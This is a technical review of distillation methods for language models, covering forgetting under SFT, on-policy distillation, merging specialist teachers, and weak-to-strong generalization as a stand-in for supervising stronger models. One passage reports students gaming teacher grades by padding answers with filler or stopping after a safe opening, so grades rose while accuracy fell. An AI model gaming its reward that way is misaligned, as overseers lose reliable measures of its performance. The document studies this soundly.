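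Stopping too early can also make SFT look worse. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics traces from a larger Qwen3 model. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 59.9%, while one pass through 20,000 examples raised it to 46.8%. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results.

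The recovery was incomplete. Ren and colleagues found that the trained models were more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that weaker students mostly copied the length of the traces. Training on a set of lower-quality mathematics solutions also reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the science questions to 38.4%.

SFT often has fewer examples to learn from, too. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning, which used eight answers to each mathematics problem, with SFT, which initially used one correct answer. The SFT answers came either from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model or from a copy of the student that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Both sets brought the student's mathematics scores close to those from reinforcement learning, but its scores on other kinds of reasoning remained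 lower. The copy's answers gave better general results than the 14-billion-parameter model's, and a mixture with 30% from the 14-billion-parameter model did better still.

The remaining gap closed when Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many answers as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, including 98,000 wrong ones. When a tenth of the answers came from the 14-billion-parameter model, SFT did better than reinforcement learning. This comparison is fairer, but SFT doesn't save compute here, since most of its data came from a model that first had to be trained with reinforcement learning.

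Answer format probably accounts for part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the student trained on one answer per problem from the 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the student must usually have failed to give its answer in a form that could be scored.

### Separating the writer from the learning rate

Piskorz and colleagues designed a comparison in which they could change one factor at a time. They trained two students, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, on medical reasoning, science questions and Countdown with three numbers. Each student learned from a teacher of the same family with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which the researchers had first trained on the task. Either the student or the teacher wrote the text, and in both cases the student learned to match the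 teacher's next-token probabilities. The researchers combined each source of text with both directions of KL divergence and two learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.00005.

For the Llama student, the best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. With either text, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the low learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the high one. Across a wider range of learning rates on Countdown, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than the student's in nearly every comparison.

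The direction of KL had more effect on accuracy. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. On the medical task at the low learning rate, reverse KL gave 69.3% with the student's text and 5.7% with the teacher's.

The two update formulas help explain this. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. Forward KL pushes the first token's score up by the difference between the two probabilities, 0.899. Reverse KL multiplies its push by the student's probability, so the push is only about 0.009. The student therefore learns little from reverse KL about the many tokens in the teacher's text that it would rarely choose.

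These experiments changed something different from the earlier studies, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. When the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities, the student trains in its own contexts, but the teacher still sets the target for each token. In reinforcement learning, and in SFT on freshly sampled answers, the targets are text the student has just written. Training therefore probably causes less forgetting when the targets are close to the student's own outputs, and using the student's own contexts is probably not enough by itself. The toy experiment with digits supports this, since SFT caused the least forgetting when its fixed labels were close to the network's own predictions.

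The learning rate also can't explain all the forgetting in other studies. Chen and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter Llama at 0.000005, half the low rate that Piskorz and colleagues used, and it still lost 28 to 39 points on other tasks after SFT on the larger model's answers. A rate that causes little forgetting in a small model may cause more in a large one, but the targets probably mattered as well.

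Reducing the learning rate can also have a cost. When Chen and colleagues cut it to a tenth for students copying their own saved answers, the students forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports the same trade-off and derives a limit on how much a model can forget in one update. The limit is proportional to

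$$\eta\sqrt{L}$$

where η is the learning rate and *L* the loss on the current batch of examples. The limit therefore rises with both the step size and the target's perplexity. A batch with a loss of 2 has twice the limit of a batch with a loss of 0.5. The paper's method takes smaller steps when the loss is high, which usually means early in training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also finds that low rates tend to preserve the original model's internal features.

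In the controlled study by Piskorz and colleagues, Countdown students that had practised on their own text were 10% to 15% more accurate when given problems with four numbers instead of three, with either direction of KL. But this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning on the harder task. Some of the students that finished highest had copied the teacher's text and started near zero.

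The student's style also depended on who wrote the training text. The researchers told a teacher to reason in Spanish while its student worked on English science questions. The student switched almost completely to Spanish in every condition except the one where it wrote the text itself and trained with reverse KL. In that condition, the teacher could still continue an English answer sensibly, so the student could match the teacher without changing language.

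Most answers in this study had only about 100 tokens, which left little room for early errors to compound. On math problems whose answers averaged 622 tokens, training on the student's own text with reverse KL gave the best score, 59.0%, compared with 53.1% before training. The researchers ran each condition only once, so this is weak evidence that who wrote the training text matters more when answers are long. In most of the experiments, the teacher also came from the same model family as the student and probably reasoned in much the same way.

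### Learning from another model's chat answers

Prasanna and colleagues, who ran the pirate experiment, trained each student on answers from a teacher in another model family. The students ranged from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to DeepSeek-V3.1, and the teachers included Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The teachers answered the Alpaca prompts, which are mostly ordinary chat requests. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

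The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and on MMLU, where the answer is a single token. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which need long reasoning, and the drops were larger on harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the Alpaca data made no difference. The drops varied greatly between pairs of models.

Qwen students got worse even after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, so imitating a less capable teacher does not explain every loss. Across all pairs, losses tended to be larger when the teacher was weaker, but that pattern came mostly from the Llama models, and the trend still predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally good.

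The researchers also considered whether surprising text might disrupt the student in general, but found that the perplexity of a teacher's answers was only weakly related to the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama 3.1 8B had higher perplexity than its chat answers and did much less harm. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that learning new facts mostly damages knowledge of similar old ones, since a list of numbers has little in common with a worked solution.

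The third hypothesis was that training had in effect added random noise to the weights. To test this, the researchers trained the student on a mix of its own answers and the teacher's, with a different label in the prompt for each kind. The trained student did badly on mathematics under the teacher's label but normally under its own, whereas random noise would have affected both.

That left the explanation the researchers favour, which is that the student adopts the teacher's way of reasoning and isn't good at using it. Qwen models normally set out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, for example, and they stopped doing so after copying Llama's chat answers. Several experiments support this explanation:

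- **Restoring the old style.** The researchers trained the impaired students briefly on chat answers that the same students had written before copying the teacher. This usually brought back most of their mathematics scores, although the answers had nothing to do with the tests.
- **Starting the answer for the student.** When they began a solution with text from the original Qwen model, the impaired Qwen student improved much faster than Llama models given the same opening.
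- **Leaving the reasoning alone.** Two Qwen3 models can work with or without a written reasoning trace. The researchers trained them on chat answers without traces and then tested them with traces switched on. The models lost less ability this way.
- **Showing the teacher's style in the prompt.** The researchers put examples of the teacher's answers in the training prompts and removed them for the test, so the student had less need to make the style its own. This helped DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen model, but did less for the smallest Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

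The quick recovery is the best evidence that the loss was mostly shallow, though we can't tell from it how much of the loss involved the order and checking of steps and how much involved simpler features such as layout and length. Other attempts at recovery worked less well. Allowing a student up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed but did not close the gap with its original version, and reinforcement learning helped only some students.

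Recovery was also less complete when the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. The Qwen students regained their scores, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama remained partly impaired. It also did badly under both prompt labels, so the evidence against general damage is weaker for that model. Each benchmark had only 200 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. The large losses far exceed that margin, but many of the differences between pairs of models may be due to chance.

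By contrast, training on the pirate answers, which the student had written itself, caused little or no loss in performance despite their unlikely words. The exception was instruction following, where pirate speech can itself break the rules of the test. Training on ordinary answers from an earlier version of the student was similarly harmless.

That differs from the heavy losses Chen and colleagues saw when students were trained on their own saved answers. The difference may come from the prompts. Alpaca covers many kinds of request, so a student's own answers to them give it examples of a wide range of behaviour. A student trained only on exam questions or number puzzles can learn to treat every prompt as one of those, even when it generated all the answers itself.

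## Teachers that grade the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and another model, usually a stronger one, grades every token. The student never copies unfamiliar text, but distance can still be a problem because the teacher has to judge text that it would not have written itself.

### How the grading works

Thinking Machines describes a round of training in four steps:

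1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. It writes nothing, so this takes a single pass.
3. Each token gets a grade, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive grades more probable and tokens with negative grades less probable.

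The updated student then writes new answers. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

where *S* and *T* are the student's and teacher's probabilities, *x* is the prompt, *y_t* is a token in the student's answer and *y_{<t}* is everything before it. This is reverse KL, measured on the student's own text.

Suppose a student works out 2 + 3 × 4 and gets 20. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each part of the answer as one token.

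| Part of the answer | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2 + 3" as the first step | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| "= 5" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| "5 × 4 = 20" | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

The teacher penalises the step where the student went wrong. The final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows from that step. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, did the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, penalised the words that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer.

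A bad grade doesn't show the student what to write instead. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that penalising a token raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. If a mediocre alternative has a probability of 0.3 and the right one 0.0003, the mediocre one's logit rises a thousand times as much. Some developers compare the teacher's and student's whole distributions, which includes every alternative token, but reverse KL still gives little weight to tokens the student rarely chooses. Even a perfect teacher would therefore struggle to teach a step the student almost never takes.

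### Accuracy and cost

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on 400,000 prompts with reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%, using about 77,000 prompts and four answers to each. The company estimates that SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation takes about a ninth as much compute as SFT if the traces already exist, and about a thirtieth as much if the teacher has to generate them.

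These savings are estimated by extending a curve well beyond the data. The essay also cites a measured comparison from the Qwen3 team, in which the student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT. From that starting point, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

In both cases, the student had been trained to imitate many answers from other models before the grading began, so on-policy distillation accounted for only part of its change from the base model.

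### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

Li, Zuo and colleagues investigated what makes a teacher's grades useful in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). At each point in the student's answer, they compared the teacher's 16 most likely next tokens with the student's and measured token overlap, the share of tokens that appear on both lists.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately with two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had similar scores on competition mathematics. One was the standard post-trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning traces switched off. They made the other by applying GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, directly to the 4-billion-parameter base model. The GRPO teacher scored slightly lower but produced the better student, and its overlap with the student was higher at the start. The two teachers' overlaps with their students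 later converged, but the standard teacher's student never caught up. Li and colleagues conclude that teacher and student need compatible "thinking patterns", or similar ways of working through a problem.

Another experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. When the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher, and their overlap rose from about 72% to 91%. When the teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which is slightly stronger than JustRL, neither accuracy nor overlap improved.

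The rise in overlap is probably more a sign of success than its cause. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability throughout training, so the tokens that joined the lists later had little influence on what the student wrote. Training on the shared tokens alone worked about as well as training on all 16. Most of the learning therefore shifted probability among tokens that were already likely under both models.

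Li and colleagues also reversed the roles, making JustRL the student. When its own earlier version graded it, JustRL lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. With the 7-billion-parameter model as teacher, it fell to about the same level along almost the same path, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL. Both teachers had learned from the same kind of R1 traces, and they apparently graded a small model's text in much the same way. The larger model's greater skill at answering hardly affected its grades. The student's limited capacity may also have contributed. Li and colleagues argue that a useful teacher must have learned something the student's own training didn't cover. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model with further reinforcement learning did help the original 1.5-billion-parameter student.

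When teacher and student are too different, a first round of SFT can help. Li and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter base student on 200,000 answers from the standard Qwen3-4B before using that model to grade it. This student started with a higher overlap with the teacher and scored well above a student that received only grades, and it kept its lead throughout training. The comparison is uneven because the student given SFT had much more training in total. Still, this method relies on copying the teacher's text, which on-policy distillation seemed to make unnecessary.

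JustRL had been trained on prompts that ended with a particular instruction. Using the same instruction during distillation was a simpler change that also raised its student's accuracy on all three tests.

### Two different GRPO teachers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the result for the GRPO teacher in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. They report that, with the same base student, a 4-billion-parameter GRPO model was the worst of four teachers, behind the standard Qwen3-4B.

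But the two GRPO teachers are different models. Li and colleagues trained theirs from the base model, and it ended up about as good as the standard teacher. Wang and colleagues appear to have started from the post-trained Qwen3-4B, since their results table labels base models separately. Their teacher averaged 65.4% on seven mathematics tests, while the untrained student averaged 4.5%. This teacher was probably much further from its student than Li and colleagues' teacher was, both in skill and in how it solved problems. If so, both studies found that a base model learns less from a teacher that solves problems very differently.

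The paper gives conflicting figures for how badly the stronger teacher did. Its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training according to the paper's discussion, but scored between 9.4% and 13.5% in the results table, depending on the version of the method. In the table, this student averaged 26.7% after ordinary on-policy distillation, compared with 28.1% for the student of a 1.7-billion-parameter GRPO teacher. When the student was the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B instead, the stronger teacher produced the better results, but only by about one point on average. A better-prepared student can probably make more use of a strong teacher, as in the studies of reasoning traces.

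The papers disagree about why teachers fail. Wang and colleagues measure a teacher's "informativeness", the average grade per token in the student's correct answers minus the average in its wrong ones. It stayed negative for the 4-billion-parameter GRPO teacher, which means that teacher graded wrong answers higher than correct ones on average. For the more successful 1.7-billion-parameter GRPO teacher, it started negative and became positive during training.

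But Li and colleagues found that their failed teacher was just as good as the successful one at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer a better average grade about 75% of the time, and JustRL did so 73% of the time. A teacher can therefore fail even when its grades favour correct answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the failed teacher's grades pushed the student's weights in conflicting directions, so the updates partly cancelled out, but they didn't test this.

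A student can also get better grades without giving better answers. Wang and colleagues saw average grades rise while accuracy fell, although Thinking Machines calls the reward "unhackable" because a student can only match its teacher's probabilities by behaving as the teacher would. Some students learned to pad their answers. An answer of 100 tokens with a total grade of −20 averages −0.2 per token, and adding 900 tokens of filler graded zero raises the average to −0.02. Other students wrote a safe opening and stopped. Limiting the size of extreme grades largely prevented both problems.

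### Learning from a teacher that can't solve the problem

A teacher can be useful even on problems it can't solve. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) compared two teachers for each of two students. Each comparison used 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved and 7,000 that both had failed. The table shows each student's average gain in points across six mathematics competitions.

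| Student | Teacher | Problems the teachers solved | Problems the teachers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1 student, 1.5B | R1 student, 7B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B, after reinforcement learning on mathematics | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The teachers attempted each problem only once, so with another try they could probably have solved some of the ones they failed. Still, the problems they solved didn't help students more than the ones they failed, as they should have if students mainly learned solutions from their teachers.

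Yang and colleagues think that students learn when to spread probability across alternatives. To test this, they built an artificial teacher from the 1.5-billion-parameter student's own probabilities. At each position, they made those probabilities as concentrated or as spread out as JustRL's, without changing the ranking of the tokens. For example, if the student gave a word 90% where JustRL's probabilities were more spread out, the artificial teacher might give that word only 60%. Its grades raised the student's average by 2.2 points after 100 updates, while JustRL's raised it by 4.8. In this case, almost half of the benefit could come from learning where to spread probability more widely.

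Another result from the same study complicates the case for compatible teachers. Across ten student-teacher pairs, the student gained more when the two models initially differed more in where they were uncertain. Initial token overlap didn't reliably predict gains, and for the Qwen student, lower overlap went with larger gains. All ten teachers were closely related to their students, so the differences may reflect something the student could learn. A difference between less similar models may instead mean that the student can't learn from the teacher, but ten pairs are too few to settle this.

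Other evidence suggests that on-policy distillation mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. When Wang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model nearly matched the students trained this way.

In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) question whether the teacher is needed at all. They checked whether a teacher's grades on the final answer favoured correct answers and penalised wrong ones. The grades did the opposite 31% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 51% of the time with a 235-billion-parameter one. This is a harsh test, because a wrong answer that follows from an earlier mistake doesn't need a second penalty. The test also counts tiny differences in probability as errors.

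In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they removed the teacher and gave the same negative grade to the least likely fifth of the tokens in each of the student's answers. The student, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning traces switched off, improved about as much as it did with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Its answers also grew to about 12,000 tokens, so the penalty may mainly have brought back long reasoning the model could already do. If penalising unlikely tokens were all that mattered, Qwen3 8B should also have helped the Qwen student in the table about as much as the other teacher did.

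This kind of training may harm the student when it uses problems the student often fails. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B only on such problems. Accuracy fell in all eight setups that they counted, even as the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's. They argue that a teacher grading a flawed attempt may score a sensible continuation of the mistake highly. The choice of teacher could also explain the result, since most of the setups used the standard Qwen3-4B, which added only 0.5 points when it taught the same student in the ten-pair comparison. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because three repeats of one setup changed the AIME score by 0, −6.7 and −20 points.

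### Grades late in a long answer

A teacher's help becomes less useful as the student's answer gets longer. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher finish. The teacher's continuations were 37 points more accurate than the student's after the first 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. Part of this decline is weak evidence about grading, because by then the student may have committed to a wrong solution.

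Unfamiliar text seems to be part of the cause. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found that a 32-billion-parameter teacher became less confident about the next token as a 1.5-billion-parameter student's answer went on. It stayed much more confident when continuing its own text. A teacher that spreads its probability over many tokens gives similar grades to very different tokens, so the student learns little from the grades. In the same study, students improved as the length limit for training answers rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, but did worse with a limit of 39,000 than with 16,000.

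One remedy is to ignore the later grades. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, stopped using grades once the teacher no longer clearly preferred one of the student's likely tokens over the others. This raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on five benchmarks from 36.8% to 40.1%. Cutting off the grades at random points worked less well. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline on incorrect attempts, and uses grades from all of a correct attempt but only from the opening of an incorrect one.

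Another remedy is to change the teacher. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), the teacher is first trained to finish the student's partial answers correctly before grading. This helps meet DAgger's condition that the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes.

### Merging several teachers

Developers also use on-policy distillation to combine specialists. They train several copies of one model by reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of task, and then have each copy grade a new student's attempts at the kind of task that copy was trained on. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, compared this with SFT on the specialists' successful answers. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of tasks. One set mixed mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other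 contained only agent tasks.

With careful tuning, SFT and on-policy distillation performed almost equally well. With either method, the 8-billion-parameter student recovered about 98% of the specialists' gains on the mixed tasks and 99% on the agent tasks. SFT took 26 GPU hours on the mixed tasks and 18 on the agent tasks, while on-policy distillation took 383 and 416. These figures exclude the compute for generating the specialists' answers, which only has to be done once. Thinking Machines found that on-policy distillation took much less compute than SFT, but its estimate was for the last ten points on a hard test, where SFT was improving very slowly.

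Poor tuning may explain some of the advantage that earlier studies reported for on-policy distillation over SFT. The best learning rates for SFT were about five times higher than those for on-policy distillation, so a shared rate puts one of them at a disadvantage. Xie and colleagues repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had led by 5.5 to 34.3 points. After they tuned each method separately and trained SFT only on successful answers, the lead shrank to between 0.1 and 2.8 points. In three of the four repeats, they tuned on the test benchmarks, so the exact scores may be too high.

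The specialists in the main experiment started as copies of the student, so they were unusually close to it. Xie and colleagues also tried larger, 8-billion-parameter specialists with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The table shows what share of the specialists' gains the student recovered and how many points its scores changed, on average, on tests outside the training tasks.

| Specialists and tasks | Gains recovered, SFT | Gains recovered, on-policy | Other tests, SFT | Other tests, on-policy |
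|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mixed | 94.7% | 96.9% | −6.3 | −6.1 |
| 1.7B, agent | 98.3% | 96.8% | −5.4 | −2.1 |
| 8B, mixed | 92.5% | 77.4% | −9.2 | −2.3 |
| 8B, agent | 99.3% | 73.3% | −14.8 | −3.3 |

The larger specialists had different gains to pass on, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. With these more distant teachers, the student learned more of the new skills from SFT than from on-policy distillation, but it also lost more of its other abilities. On-policy distillation limited both effects by keeping the student closer to its starting point.

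## Strong models trained on weaker models' labels

In most of the comparisons so far, students did worse when they copied their teachers imperfectly, but a student that imperfectly copies a weaker teacher can outperform it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* because they expected that people would one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained large models on labels produced by small ones. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the large model outperforms its supervisor.

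### Measuring the gap

The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the ceiling, estimates the best the student could do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

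$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 70%. The student has recovered 10 of the 20 points, or half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The table shows the results of plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels.

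| Task | What the model predicts | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | One of two labels, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size |
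| ChatGPT preference data | Which of two replies a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The weak result on preferences matters most for alignment, because developers use such predictions as the reward when they train chatbots by reinforcement learning.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but that is a low bar for a much larger model. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so training on the labels had made them lose some of the skill they got from pretraining. Chess results improved when each model in a chain of supervisors labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one. The same approach helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on preferences.

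### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data, a student trained to predict its supervisor's labels would also learn to reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor. On the preference task, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by 15 percentage points, although finding that moment requires the correct labels.

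When the supervisor had answered a test question wrongly, larger students were also less likely to give the same wrong answer, even though a larger network has more capacity to fit any set of labels. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. A correct label probably matches a distinction the student already makes, while a small model's mistake may depend on a confusion the student doesn't share.

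To encourage this kind of disagreement, they added a "confidence loss", which replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,\hat{s}$$

Here *w* is the supervisor's probability for "yes", and *ŝ* is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, α, the weight on *ŝ*, rises to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. At that weight, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student's prediction rounds to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, which is much closer to the student's answer than to the supervisor's.

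With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. It slightly hurt smaller students, whose own predictions were less reliable. The rounding rule also requires knowing how common each answer is, so the method doesn't extend easily to written text.

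In an appendix to the paper, the researchers test what happens when mistakes are easier or harder to copy. In one experiment, supervisors and students were simple classifiers that used the internal features of a single language model. Each student had all of its supervisor's features and more, so it could in principle copy the supervisor exactly. These students hardly improved on their supervisors. When the researchers instead made the same number of errors at random, students became much more accurate than their labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. They then added random errors to one supervisor's labels, and the student removed most of the effect of the added errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

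The most extreme test added the supervisor's label to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could copy the label directly from the prompt. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

Burns and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt their own main results. Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at predicting what people write, including their misconceptions, but little at predicting a small classifier's mistakes. A future model supervised by people may therefore copy its supervisors' errors much more easily than these students did.

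### A theorem about disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. The theorem covers models that predict numbers. If *d* is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, then

$$d(\text{student},\text{truth})\le d(\text{supervisor},\text{truth})-d(\text{student},\text{supervisor})$$

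The last term is the misfit, the error that remains on the supervisor's labels after the student has fitted them as well as it can.

Suppose an essay deserves a grade of 4, and a weak grader gives it 3 in one font and 7 in another. The grader's average squared error is (1 + 9)/2, or 5. The student's internal features don't include the font, so it has to give both copies the same grade, and the grade that best fits the labels is 5. Its misfit with the labels is (4 + 4)/2, or 4, and its squared error is 1, which is the grader's error minus the misfit, as the formula allows. The student has removed the error caused by the font but still grades too high, as the grader does on average. A student that could detect the font would have copied both grades, so its misfit would be 0 and its error would be 5, the same as the grader's.

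The theorem needs three assumptions:

- **The student can blend its options.** For any two functions the student could learn, it could also learn any weighted average of them. This holds when training changes only the last linear layer of a network, but not generally when it changes the whole network.
- **The truth is within reach.** One of the functions the student could learn is exactly correct.
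- **Training succeeds.** The student finds the function closest to the supervisor's labels, over all the data it could meet.

The proof is geometric and treats each model's predictions as a point. Training picks the point nearest the supervisor from the set of points the student can represent. The truth is also in this set, and because the set is convex, the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

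A second version of the theorem allows for limited data and a best possible student that is slightly wrong, but it adds error terms. In simulations and in tests on predicting molecular properties, the student's gain was close to its misfit. But the theorem doesn't cover tasks with a fixed set of labels, so it doesn't strictly apply to the benchmarks in the OpenAI study, and it applies even less to written answers.

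### Supervisors with different knowledge

Misfit can be measured only after training. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure that predicts the gain before training. They measured how much more often two models agree than they would by chance. Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% of them if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5.

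The researchers trained 12 pairs of models with the confidence loss on 15 of the language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they were initially less similar to their supervisors (correlation −0.85). Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, because the researchers had already fine-tuned the supervisors, but not the students, on each task. After they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35. They note that a correlation can't establish that the difference in knowledge causes the gain.

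The students averaged 75.1% before training and 82.5% after, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors and 86.3% for the ceiling models. To see where the improvement came from, Goel and colleagues grouped the test questions by which models answered them correctly. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time. It must have relied on its own knowledge for those answers, since the supervisor got them wrong. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge it learned from the supervisor. That figure probably overstates the supervisor's contribution, since retraining the same model on correct labels would also change some of its borderline answers.

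The student can therefore gain from a weaker teacher both by using what it already knows and by learning what only the teacher knows. Suitable teachers may become harder to find, though. Goel and colleagues found across 130 models that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

### How much the student already knows

Weak labels can draw out only knowledge the student already has. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with checkpoints saved throughout the pretraining of two language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Supervisors with about a billion parameters labelled which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors. Later ones succeeded, after which more pretraining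 brought little improvement.

Students did better when a simple linear classifier could already read the right distinction from their internal features. For Pythia on harmlessness, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in student results and predicted them better than pretraining loss did. This close relation is partly expected, because the students in this study were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen network. Yao and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that a student starting from random weights can fail on a hard task even with correct labels, while one that starts near the right answer can overcome some bias in its supervisor.

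Pretraining could also make the results look too good. Burns and colleagues note that their models' pretraining data probably included questions like those in the benchmarks, along with human answers. No such text would exist for a task beyond human ability. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two networks pretrained on images without category labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%. One student scored 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other scored 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. They recovered 58% and 42% of the gap, respectively. Students can therefore recover part of the gap without having seen answers in pretraining, although classifying photographs is still a task people do easily.

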